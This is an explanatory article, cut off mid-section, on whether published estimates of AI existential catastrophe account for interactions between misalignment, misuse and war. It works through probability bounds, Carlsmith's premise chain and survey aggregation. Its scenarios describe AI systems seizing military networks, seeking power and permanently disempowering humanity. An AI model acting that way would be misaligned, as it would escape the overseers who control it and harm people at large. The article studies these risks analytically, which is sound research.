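# Do published estimates of AI catastrophe account for interactions between misalignment, misuse and conflict?

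## What would it mean for an estimate to count interactions?

Researchers, forecasters and heads of AI companies have published probabilities that artificial intelligence (AI) will lead to an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord defines such a catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which includes extinction and a collapse or dystopia from which people never recover. Some authors break an argument into premises and multiply their probabilities. Others survey AI researchers, run forecasting tournaments or state their own beliefs. AI could cause a catastrophe in more than one way, and one way can make another more likely or more severe. Whether an estimate accounts for these interactions depends largely on what its author was estimating.

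Three routes to AI catastrophe recur in the literature. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example by building a biological weapon with its help. Conflict means war between states, or rivalry that makes war likelier, where AI plays a part. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives the example of preventive war, in which a state attacks first because it expects a rival to gain decisive power from artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means a system at least as able as the best humans in every cognitive field. The paper also describes how AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. Autonomous weapons might disable command centres, intelligence systems might locate hidden submarines and warheads, and faster military decisions might leave no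 time for rival governments to talk by hotline.

Now suppose that two nuclear-armed states are at war. The losing side has an AI system for running cyber operations, and the engineers want another year to test it, but the commanders deploy it anyway. The system turns out to have aims that nobody intended, and it uses its access to military networks to take control of far more than its operators meant it to have. The catastrophe required both the war and the system, because the war would otherwise have ended without destroying humanity's future, and the system would have done no harm in the laboratory. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a similar case, in which an arms race makes AI weapons more potent and more autonomous, so that a loss of control becomes deadlier and "potentially existential".

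Authors also divide the routes differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) collects many such schemes. One lists misalignment, single points of failure and overreliance; another lists malicious use, AI races, organizational risks and rogue AIs; a third groups accidents with misuse and separates both from misaligned goals. The wartime deployment would fall under a different heading in each.

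### Marginal, conditional and joint probability

Picture 1,000 equally likely futures. Great powers go to war in 200 of them. A misaligned AI system causes an existential catastrophe in 100 of the 1,000, and of those 100 futures, 64 are peaceful and 36 contain the war. (All of these numbers are invented.)

The *marginal* probability of an event is the share of all futures that contain it, whatever else happens in them. It is 100 in 1,000, or 10%, for misalignment catastrophe and 200 in 1,000, or 20%, for war. The *joint* probability of two events is the share of all futures that contain both, which here is 36 in 1,000, or 3.6%. The *conditional* probability of one event given another is the share of futures containing the second event that also contain the first. The probability of misalignment catastrophe is 36 in 200, or 18%, given war and 64 in 800, or 8%, given peace.

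Two rules connect these quantities. A joint probability equals a marginal probability times a conditional one, so 20% × 18% gives the 3.6%. And a marginal probability is an average of conditional ones, weighted by how often each condition holds:

20% × 18% + 80% × 8% = 10%.

Two events are *independent* when knowing about one does not change the probability of the other. War and misalignment catastrophe would be independent here if 20 of the 200 war futures (10%) ended in misalignment catastrophe. The actual number is 36, so misalignment catastrophe is more likely in futures with war.

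An estimator who pictures only a peaceful world when thinking about misalignment will answer 8%, but the correct answer is the marginal probability, which is 10%. The two-point difference comes entirely from the effect of war on misalignment, and the estimator may have made no mistake about AI.

### Three ways to reach a total

A total is the probability of catastrophe by any route within a stated scope. The simplest way to get one is to estimate the probability of each route separately and add the results. The scope must be defined carefully because misalignment, misuse and conflict are not the only routes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list two more, an accumulation of social disruptions that ends in collapse and a gradual, voluntary transfer of power to AI systems that each do what their users want. The estimates must also use the same definition of catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum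 set the threshold at 100 million deaths or something comparably bad, which is much lower than Ord's, so their probabilities can't sensibly be added to his.

Another way is to chain conditional probabilities. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, presents the case about misaligned AI as a short series of claims: some systems become capable enough to be dangerous, some of those develop misaligned goals, some of the misaligned ones seek power, and the result is permanent human disempowerment. Carlsmith (2022) gives a more detailed chain. If the first claim has a probability of 80%, and each later claim has a probability of 50% given the ones before it, the product is 80% × 50% × 50% × 50%, or 10%. This is a route estimate for misalignment, and it excludes misuse unless someone adds a branch. A chain can include the effect of war if the estimator averages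 over war and peace at each step, but the method does not require this.

The last way is to ask people for a single overall probability of catastrophe. That number can include every interaction, because respondents are free to consider any scenario. But it is very hard to tell from the number which interactions a respondent considered, since someone who never thought about war and someone who thought about it at length and dismissed it may both answer 10%.

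### How far the total can lie from the sum

Suppose that the route estimates are 10% for misalignment, 3% for misuse and 2% for conflict, and that each includes every catastrophe in which the route took part. The total then has limits that hold whatever the relation between the routes:

largest route estimate ≤ total ≤ sum of the route estimates (and never more than 100%).

The lower limit holds because 10% of futures contain a misalignment catastrophe, and adding other routes cannot remove any of those futures. The upper limit holds because the total is largest when no future is counted under more than one route. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, credits the mathematician Maurice Fréchet with proving in 1935 that these are the tightest possible limits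 when nothing is known about how the events depend on one another.

For 10%, 3% and 2% the calculation goes as follows.

- If the routes never coincide, the total is the sum, 15%.
- If they are independent, the probability of escaping all three is 90% × 97% × 98%, or about 85.6%, which leaves a total of 14.4%.
- If every misuse and conflict catastrophe is also a misalignment catastrophe, the total is 10%.

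So the total can fall 4.4 points below the independence figure but rise only about half a point above it, because rare events seldom coincide by chance and removing their overlap adds little to the total. A formula from Ferson and colleagues for the correlation between two events shows the same asymmetry. For events with probabilities of 10% and 3%, the correlation can be as high as 0.53, when the smaller event lies wholly inside the larger one, but no lower than −0.06, when the two never occur together. The range of possible totals is wider for larger estimates. With one route at 60% and another at 50%, independence gives 80% and the limits are 60% and 100%.

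The 14.4% figure does not require the assumption of independence. Suppose that the 3% is the probability of a misuse catastrophe *given* that misalignment has not already caused one, and the 2% is the probability of a conflict catastrophe given that neither of the others has happened. The total is then 10%, plus 3% of the remaining 90%, plus 2% of what remains after that, which is again 14.4%. Two people can therefore publish identical estimates for each route but mean different things, because one means marginal probabilities and the other means conditional ones.

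To calculate the exact total from the three marginal estimates, an analyst would need four more numbers: the joint probability of each pair of routes and the joint probability of all three. The analyst would add the marginal estimates, subtract the probabilities for the pairs, and add back the probability for all three. With only the marginal estimates, the analyst can place the total within the limits above but can't determine its exact value.

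### The attribution rule

Those limits depend on each route estimate including every catastrophe to which the route contributed. A question can use a different rule for attributing catastrophes with several causes, and the same three estimates can imply quite different totals depending on the rule.

Suppose that compound catastrophes like the wartime deployment, each needing exactly two routes, have a combined probability of 4%. Suppose also that no other catastrophe belongs to more than one route.

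| What each route estimate covers | Total implied by 10%, 3% and 2% |
|---|---|
| Every catastrophe in which the route took part | 11% |
| Every catastrophe of which the route was the main cause | 15% |
| Only catastrophes that the route causes alone | 19% |

Under the rule in the top row, two route estimates include each compound catastrophe, so adding them counts those four percentage points twice. The total cannot exceed the sum of 15%, however common compound catastrophes are. Under a main-cause rule, each catastrophe is counted in only one estimate, so the sum equals the total. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses this type of rule, sorting risks by who or what bears primary responsibility, though it notes that many risks combine several causal pathways or fit no category cleanly. Under the rule in the bottom row, no route estimate includes compound catastrophes, so an analyst has to add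 them separately, which raises the total to 19%.

Even "alone" can mean two things. If it means the other routes contributed nothing, the total is exactly 19%. If it means the route would have been enough by itself, the same future may contain two sufficient causes, and the total could be anywhere from 14% to 19%.

Many published figures come with no rule for what they count. For example, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence" within a century at 1 in 10. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, the forum writer MichaelA lists several things the phrase might cover, including systems that seize power for themselves, systems that faithfully serve a malicious operator, and systems that destabilise nuclear strategy as a by-product of doing their job. He could not tell whether the estimate covered all of these or only some, and,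 if only some, whether Ord thought the others negligible or had not estimated them.

### Five relations between routes

The word "interaction" covers several relations that push a total in different directions.

Routes overlap when one catastrophe belongs to two of them, and an analyst who adds the route estimates counts that catastrophe twice. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* has a case in which a malicious person gives AI agents ambitious goals and little supervision, and the agents begin to seek power on their own. This is both misuse by the person and misalignment in the agents. Overlap makes the total probability of catastrophe smaller than the sum of the route estimates, but it does not change the probability of either route.

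A causal link does change probabilities. In another case from the same work, a company racing its competitors spends less on information security, one of its AI systems leaks, and someone with harmful aims gets hold of it, so the race has made misuse more likely. AI-enabled cyberattacks could also make war more likely, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* mentions cascades in which misuse enables misalignment. In the 1,000 futures above, war raised the conditional probability of misalignment catastrophe from 8% to 18%.

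Joint necessity is stronger than a causal link, because neither route would produce the catastrophe without the other, as in the wartime deployment. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, since a war that makes deployment more likely will be necessary for the catastrophe in some futures and only helpful in others. If the war futures had ended in misalignment catastrophe at the peacetime rate of 8%, there would have been 16 such catastrophes instead of 36, so about 20 of the 36 needed the war. Under a rule that counts participation, those 20 futures count toward both misalignment and conflict. They make up 2% of all futures, so a conflict estimate of 2% could consist entirely of catastrophes that the misalignment estimate already includes.

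Routes may also become more or less likely together because they share a cause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race to AGI would raise the risks of misaligned takeover, misuse and preventive war at once, since racing means trading safety for speed. Engineers call this common-cause failure, as when a fire or flood disables several components that the designer had treated as separate. Ferson and colleagues report that common causes can often outweigh random failures of individual parts. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki ask analysts to distinguish common causes from propagation, in which one failure causes the next. Cutting the link between two routes stops propagation between them but doesn't remove a common cause.

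Finally, one route can prevent another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that a misuse catastrophe through AGI seems to require an AGI that is aligned at least enough to obey. A dictator, for example, cannot rule through a system that ignores instructions. Suppose that AGI is misaligned in 40% of futures and a quarter of those end in takeover, while 5% of the aligned futures end in catastrophic misuse. The estimates are then 10% for misalignment and 3% for misuse. If alignment research halves the misaligned share to 20%, the misalignment estimate falls to 5%, but the misuse estimate rises to 4% because there are more obedient systems to misuse. The total falls from 13% to 9%, which is one point less than the fall in the misalignment estimate.

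Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe the relation between alignment and misuse risk as a tradeoff that depends on context, and they deny that anyone could prove a dilemma from the concepts alone. They think alignment methods could in principle leave misuse risk unchanged, but that many current methods plausibly raise it. Their argument is about very capable systems, and it applies less strongly to a terrorist who needs only some technical help from a weaker one.

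### Why correlation lowers a total and an omitted cause raises it

If the estimate for each route is fixed, positive correlation between the routes lowers the total probability of catastrophe, though people sometimes reason that it raises it. The catastrophes occur together more often, so more futures have none. Ferson and colleagues put the total for two positively dependent events between the larger probability and the value under independence, and for two negatively dependent events between the value under independence and the sum. With routes at 10% and 3%, the total is between 10% and 12.7% under positive dependence and between 12.7% and 13% under negative dependence.

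The intuition behind the mistake is sound, though, because a correlation is often a sign of a cause that the route estimates missed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that states race to AGI. With a race, the probability of catastrophe is 16% from misalignment and 5% from misuse. Without one, the probabilities are 4% and 1%. The marginal estimates are the averages, 10% and 3%. If the race is the only link between the two routes, the total probability of catastrophe is 20.2% with a race and 5.0% without one, which averages to 12.6%. Treating the marginal estimates as independent would give 12.7%, so the shared cause lowers the total by about 0.1 percentage points.

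An estimator who never considered a race and assumed the calm world throughout would put the two routes at 4% and 1%, for a total of about 5%. Adding the race brings the total to 12.6%, more than seven points higher. No later adjustment for correlation can make up this difference, because the effect of racing is missing from the route estimates. The earlier calculation described the same world but had already included that effect in its route estimates, so it needed only a small correction for overlap.

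Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about expected losses. Expected losses from different domains can be added correctly whether or not the domains depend on one another. But trouble in one domain may increase the loss in another, so an analyst has to assess each loss within the interacting system, not in a scenario where everything else goes well. The same holds for route estimates. Accounting for an omitted link can also lower a total. For example, an estimator who ignored forestalling might give misuse the full 5% from the aligned futures, even though misuse catastrophe is possible in only 60% of futures, which makes its marginal probability 3%.

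### A partition that needs no independence assumption

It is possible to divide a total so that no case counts twice and no assumption about independence is necessary. Sienicki and Sienicki do this by asking whether an existential outcome comes with a civilisation-scale catastrophe or without one. They write E for an existential outcome, meaning human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation or permanent human disempowerment, and C for a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part. Then

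P(E) = p_cat × (1 − Q_cat) + P(E without C).

Here p_cat is the probability of C, and Q_cat is the probability of avoiding all three existential outcomes given C. The last term covers futures in which humanity gradually loses its influence without a disaster. Every existential outcome falls into exactly one of the two branches, so the formula holds however the causes interact. Leaving out the last term amounts to assuming it is zero.

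Sienicki and Sienicki give no numerical estimate for any of these quantities. With invented figures of 20% for p_cat, 60% for Q_cat and 2% for the last term, the catastrophe branch contributes 8% and the total is 10%. A war could raise the total in two ways, by making a catastrophe more likely and by wrecking the institutions that would organise a recovery. If p_cat rose to 25% and Q_cat fell to 50%, the total would be 14.5%. Q_cat can also fall when the total falls, so it needs to be read together with p_cat. Suppose a new safeguard halves p_cat from 20% to 10%, mostly by preventing disasters from which people would have recovered, and the catastrophe branch shrinks from 8% to 7%. Q_cat then drops from 60% to 30%, although the total falls from 10% to 9%.

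The formula separates cases by whether there is a catastrophe, so misalignment, misuse and conflict can each contribute to both branches, separately or together. It does not show how much any one of them adds. Elsewhere in the paper, Sienicki and Sienicki give a function that would combine scores for autonomous misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competition. They leave it as a placeholder because specifying it would require defining the scores compatibly and accounting explicitly for overlap and dependence.

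## Does Carlsmith's chain of premises count misuse and conflict?

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability that misaligned AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He broke the argument into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5%. That figure counts misuse and war only where they help a misaligned system take power. It excludes catastrophes in which people use obedient AI systems to subjugate everyone else, and wars that destroy civilisation while every AI system stays under human control.

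### The six premises

The premises concern AI systems with three properties. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand, about as well as people do, what they could achieve with more power. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He is concerned that a problem with such a system's objectives could lead it to seek power in ways nobody intended.

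| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
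| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability is conditional on the premises above it. The 65% for premise 4, for example, applies only to the 20.8% of futures in which the first three premises hold. Carlsmith says that those premises raise the probability of premise 4 a lot, because they describe a world in which developers are probably building misaligned systems and at least some people are tempted to deploy them. An appendix to the report shows a smaller effect of the same kind, when he merges the six premises into three and drops the one about incentives. His probability for the alignment premise then falls from 40% to 35%, since a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive when nobody has a strong reason to build one. The chain therefore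 accounts for dependence between the steps of this one route.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note includes no new probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had changed. Raising premise 1 to 90% and premise 3 to 60% would give 10.7%, but many other changes would also bring the product above 10%. His original estimate was also uncertain. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and he reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

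### Where misuse and war could enter

In a footnote to his report, Carlsmith excludes scenarios that don't centre on misaligned power-seeking, such as "ones where AI systems empower human actors in the wrong ways". He also excludes misalignment that leads to catastrophe without any bid for power. He would add a percentage point or two to his estimate for power-seeking scenarios that don't meet one of his premises, such as scientists building a misaligned system out of curiosity or someone releasing one by accident.

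Whether Carlsmith's estimate covers a catastrophe with several causes depends mainly on premise 4. A dictator who rules through an obedient AI system does not satisfy that premise, because the system does what its operator intended. A nuclear war that begins because AI has weakened deterrence does not satisfy it either, because no system sought power for itself. But if a criminal steals and uses a model, and the model then pursues aims the criminal never gave it, any human disempowerment that results would satisfy premises 4 and 5, even though the theft was a misuse. The wartime deployment in the previous section also satisfies both premises. In principle, then, Carlsmith's figure includes catastrophes that combine misaligned power-seeking with misuse or conflict, but excludes misuse and war on their own.

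Whether Carlsmith's probabilities account for misuse and conflict depends in practice on what he had in mind when he chose them, and that clearly included rivalry. For premise 3, he mentions "dysfunctional competitive dynamics" that could lead people to deploy systems they know might be misaligned. For premise 4, he expects less responsible actors to start using APS systems despite the danger and others to follow for fear of falling behind, and he is pessimistic about international coordination. For premise 5, he argues that a safety method that costs money or reduces capability puts cautious developers at a disadvantage, including those trying to defend against misaligned systems. All of this would apply to states preparing for war as well as to companies competing for customers.

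Carlsmith's explanations of the six probabilities do not mention war between states or deliberate misuse. The figures for premises 3 to 5 may already include some of the effect of war, under the heading of competition. If so, an analyst who added a full correction for war would count that part twice. War could also either raise or lower the estimate. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system might behave well until other systems have disrupted civilisation enough to make a bid for power worthwhile, and a war could cause the same disruption. But a war that wrecked chip factories could delay APS systems past 2070 and so lower the probability of premise 1.

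### How other people filled in the chain

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities for the premises, and their answers varied widely. An interactive version of Carlsmith's chain in the modelling software Analytica includes these answers, which imply a median overall probability of about 9%. A distribution fitted to the answers puts roughly one expert in ten above 17% and one in twenty above 27%. A few reviewers have no overall probability in the model because they were reluctant to accept the six-step breakdown.

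Another set of answers comes from *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a health economist's entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder. The author surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves at least marginal experts. The questions followed Carlsmith's chain, but they assumed that someone invents AGI, set no deadline, and added a step about misuse.

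| Step, given the earlier ones | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build at first than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately tasks AGI with actions that would be catastrophic for humanity | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
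| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the steps** | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| **Total stated directly** | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Carlsmith's own premises imply a 7.9% risk once APS systems are possible. The respondents' higher figures are unsurprising, because their estimates had no deadline and they belonged to communities that worry about AI.

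The last two rows show how well the chain matches people's beliefs about the overall probability. The author considers the two totals roughly consistent, and they are fairly close for such an uncertain question. But the direct total is higher in both groups, by about a quarter among all respondents and a third among the experts. Respondents may have thought of ways to lose control of AGI that skip one of the steps. They may also have failed to raise their later probabilities enough when told to assume the earlier steps. The survey can't separate these explanations.

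The misuse step matters more for interactions. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* describes Carlsmith's chain as failing to distinguish an out-of-control AI from a controlled one that people misuse. This seems to conflict with his footnote, which excludes misuse. Because of this reading, the author added a step to remove misuse. The respondents' 62.5% for that step implies a 37.5% chance that someone *would* deliberately give AGI a catastrophic task, given the two earlier steps. The chain excludes all of those futures. Without the step, and with the later answers unchanged, the product would have been 29.9% instead of 18.7%.

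The 37.5% is not an estimate of misuse catastrophe, since a system can fail at a catastrophic task that a person gives it. But the step removes more than pure misuse. For example, a government might order one AGI to wage a genocidal war and lose control of another during the fighting. The first order ends the branch, so the product leaves out the later loss of control, even though misaligned AI caused the final disaster. Respondents who had such cases in mind could still have included them in the direct total, which would be one more reason for it to exceed the product.

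### The multiple-stage fallacy

The more premises an argument has, the lower the product of their probabilities tends to be. Someone who never gives more than 90% to any claim about the future can reach at most 53% with six premises and 28% with twelve, whatever the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith discusses it and names three ways a chain of premises can go wrong. People may struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. Their reluctance to give high probabilities may make the answer depend on the number of steps. The conclusion may also be true even if one of the premises is false.

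One reader of the draft thought that something like this must have happened. A 5% estimate means 95% confidence that there will be no such catastrophe by 2070, which the reader found far too confident when the evidence seemed to point towards danger. Carlsmith replied that a direct estimate has the opposite weakness, because it can hide how many things have to happen. Another participant said that good forecasters often break questions into steps, as Carlsmith did, because people tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic will follow from a worrying first event.

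The chain's arithmetic is valid however strongly the premises depend on one another, so an estimator who conditions each premise correctly on the earlier ones avoids the first two problems. But this is hard to do, as the possibility of war shows.

Take just two premises. The first is that a misaligned system does serious damage after deployment, and the second is that its power-seeking then grows until it disempowers humanity. Suppose that war breaks out in 20% of futures, and use these invented probabilities:

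- In war, the first premise has a probability of 80% and the second, given the first, 60%.
- In peace, the probabilities are 30% and 20%.

Averaged over war and peace, the first premise has a probability of 40%. The estimator must then assume that it is true when estimating the second, and this assumption makes war more likely. War accounts for 16 of the 40 percentage points, so 40% of futures with serious damage involve war, compared with 20% of all futures. The second premise has a probability of 60% in war and 20% in peace, so its probability given the first is 40% × 60% + 60% × 20%, or 36%, and the product of the two premises is 14.4%. Averaging the second premise over war and peace in the original proportions would give 28% and a product of 11.2%, which is too low.

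The first answer is too low by more than a fifth, although every number in it was correct. An estimator who updates on the earlier premise doesn't need a separate correction for the war. Without that update, the total will usually be too low when one cause makes several premises more likely, and too high when it makes one premise more likely and another less likely.

Participants at a workshop on the Analytica version of the chain ran into this difficulty with premise 4. Premise 3 can be true even if some careful developers build aligned systems. So anyone assigning a probability to premise 4 has to average over futures where aligned systems are already helping with defence, where early accidents provoked a strong response, where a single system becomes powerful too quickly for anyone to react, and where every system is misaligned. Each of these futures may or may not include a war.

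Better conditioning doesn't fix the third problem, because multiplying the premises' probabilities leaves out any catastrophe that bypasses a premise. Carlsmith accepts this and calls his figure a lower bound even on the risk from power-seeking AI.

### Drawing the premises independently

The dependence discussed so far is between events, but a person's errors can also be dependent. Someone who is too optimistic about alignment may also be too optimistic about containment, and an analyst who combines many people's answers has to decide how to handle this.

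The main result of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* comes from a simulation that treats the survey answers as independent. The simulation picks one respondent's answer at random for each step, then multiplies these answers to get an overall probability. One run might combine the first respondent's view of incentives with the ninth's view of alignment and the thirtieth's view of containment. In 5,000 runs, about half of the probabilities were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or more. The headline figure is 1.6%, far below the 18.7% that comes from multiplying the average answers.

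The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humans have found no sign of other civilisations. A formula for the expected number of civilisations in the galaxy multiplies many uncertain quantities. Suppose there is a 50% chance of ten billion other civilisations and a 50% chance of none. The expected number is five billion, yet there is a 50% chance that humans are alone. Sandberg and his colleagues argued that earlier researchers should have looked at the chance of none instead of the expected number. A product of probabilities is very low if any one of them is very low, because none of the others can exceed 100%.

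But the question about AI is different and has a different answer. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%. The overall probability of catastrophe is then the average, about 15%. That remains the right estimate today, even though the true risk may well be the lower one and it could be very useful to find out which it is.

The 1.6% is another kind of average, the geometric mean of the odds, which is 2% for the two risks in this example. Some forecasters favour it for pooling different people's judgements, and there is evidence that it works well for that. The author considers it a reasonable default here, but concedes that one could also defend the simple average, which is about 9.6% for the simulated totals. The simple average seems the better choice for a probability of catastrophe. Most of the simulated totals also mix several people's answers, so they are not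 forecasts that anybody made.

In the Analytica model, the apparent fall in risk comes from widening the uncertainty around each of Carlsmith's probabilities, which lowered the median total from 5% to about 0.75% but barely moved the mean. The model's builders also point out that the effect reverses when the argument is about survival. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that humanity survives only if a number of things all go right. When uncertain probabilities for those events are multiplied, the median chance of survival falls as uncertainty grows, and the world looks more dangerous. Neither change in the median is a reason to revise the overall probability.

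### When one person's optimism runs through every premise

The mean does change when the uncertain probabilities are correlated. For two premises with uncertain probabilities *x* and *y*, the mean of the product is

mean(*xy*) = mean(*x*) × mean(*y*) + covariance(*x*, *y*).

The covariance is positive when high values of *x* tend to come with high values of *y*. A simulation that draws *x* and *y* independently sets it to zero.

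A reader of the essay illustrated the objection with two imaginary forecasters. Aida gives every premise 10%, and Bjorn gives every premise 99%. The example starts with two premises and assumes that the analyst trusts both forecasters equally.

- If the analyst keeps each person's answers together, Aida's total is 1% and Bjorn's is 98%. The mean is 49.5%.
- If the analyst draws each answer separately, each premise has a mean of 54.5%, and the mean of the product is 29.7%.
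- If the two forecasters instead took opposite views on each premise, so that each gave one of them 10% and the other 99%, both totals would be 9.9%, and so would the mean.

The average answer to each premise is the same in all three cases, so the correlation between answers alone moves the total from 9.9% to 49.5%. With six premises the gap is much wider. The mean total is 47% if each person's answers are kept together and 2.6% if the analyst draws each answer separately, because all six answers then very rarely come from Bjorn.

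The reader suspected that real researchers differ in roughly this way, with some more optimistic than others about every stage. The essay's author called this the strongest argument against the method and responded with a table of the correlations between survey answers. There were more correlations than chance would produce, and more were positive than negative. Most involved the question about the difficulty of alignment. The author took this as some evidence of a general optimism across people's answers, but not enough to overturn the result. In an earlier check, the author had merged some of the steps, leaving four. This made very low totals somewhat less common but hardly changed the headline average.

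A second reader proposed a more direct test, which was to multiply each respondent's own answers and compare the results with the simulation.

| How the author formed each total | Simple mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| From randomly drawn answers | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| From one person's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Because some answers are missing, the two rows would not match exactly even if there were no correlation. Still, the gap is large, with the simple mean nearly doubling when each person's answers stay together. The author concluded that the simulation might understate the result by about half, which was too much to ignore but not enough to discredit the approach. That seems fair for the claim that low totals are common. But the understatement is a serious problem for the overall probability of catastrophe, because assuming independence removes almost eight of the 17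 percentage points.

The cause of the correlation is less clear. It may come from temperament, in which case a pessimistic respondent's six answers partly repeat the same error. Or it may come from a belief that influences several answers and could turn out to be true. For example, a respondent who expects an arms race has good reason to think both reckless deployment and a failure of containment are likely. The simulation would pair that person's answer about deployment with someone else's answer about containment and lose the connection. The survey didn't ask respondents for their reasons, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from beliefs about rivalry or war.

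Carlsmith had noticed a related problem in his own work. He sampled from ranges for his premises and got a somewhat narrower spread of totals, but warned that this left out certain correlations. The Analytica model doesn't solve this problem, because it treats the uncertainties around the premises as independent, even though its builders think the premises are probably correlated for many reasons. It does show why dependence matters, since the formula above gives the wrong mean if the covariance is wrong.

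### More than one system, and more than one layer

Even if the correlations between the six premises were estimated correctly, the structure of the chain could be wrong. The simulation follows only one AGI, the one that comes closest to causing a catastrophe. Its author acknowledged this and left structural uncertainty for a separate essay. If containing one system doesn't help to contain the next, the chain is the wrong model of the danger. Ten systems that each carried an independent 1% risk would together carry a risk of 9.6%. If the risk came entirely from a single flaw that either all of them had or none did, the total would stay at 1%. An estimate for a world with many developers therefore needs an assumption about how correlated their failures would be, and a war that pushed all the developers to cut corners at once would increase that correlation.

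In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reverse Carlsmith's question and ask what could save humanity. They describe four possible layers of protection. Scientific obstacles might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems do arrive, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail, so the probability of destruction is again a product of conditional probabilities, each the chance that a layer fails given that the previous ones have failed. If each layer has a 50% chance of success, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. An optimist's 90% gives 0.01%, and a pessimist's 10% gives about 66%.

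These figures are not comparable with Carlsmith's, because Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years, count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as well as extinction, and cover more routes to these outcomes. Their first layer succeeds only if AI is too weak to destroy humanity, whether through misaligned systems or through misuse by terrorists. They acknowledge an unclear case, in which a fairly weak AI system gives an already powerful terrorist group the last bit of help it needs. Such a catastrophe could be attributed to either the AI or the terrorists, and they think the choice makes little difference to their analysis. This broad scope matters less for the later layers, because the arguments about them mostly concern AI systems in conflict with humans. Cappelen and colleagues don't estimate separately how much of the total comes from misuse or from military weapons.

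Cappelen and colleagues say that survival depends partly on whether the layers fail independently. Multiplying conditional probabilities works in either case, but only if the estimator adjusts each probability for the failures before it. Suppose that each of four layers fails in half of all futures. If the failures are independent, all four layers fail in 6.25% of futures. If a single cause, such as a race between rival states, makes them all fail together, they do so in 50%. Cappelen and colleagues identify one such shared cause, strategic conflict between AI systems and humans, which would make the systems harder to align and to oversee.

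In one of their examples, the success of one safety layer weakens another. A safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. To illustrate the effect on a total with invented numbers, suppose each of four layers has a 50% chance of success. Better oversight then raises the last layer's chance to 60%, but the lack of visible accidents lowers the chance of a ban to 30%. The probability of destruction rises from 6.25% to 7%.

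## What do surveys that ask for one total measure?

Carlsmith's premises determine which catastrophes his estimate counts. A survey can instead ask for the probability of an AI catastrophe from any cause and let each respondent decide which scenarios to consider. The best-known surveys of this kind come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2022 and 2023, it also asked some of them a narrower question about people failing to control AI. The median answer to the narrower question was twice as high, even though it seems to cover only some of the catastrophes included in the broader question.

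### The four AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues to take its surveys. The 2016 survey asked 352 respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 5% for the worst effect, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person's answers had to add up to 100%, but the five medians add up to only 80% because medians, unlike means, don't generally add up to the total.

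The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from two conferences. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was again 5%. AI Impacts also began asking directly for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents, chosen at random, estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause this outcome, while others estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause it.

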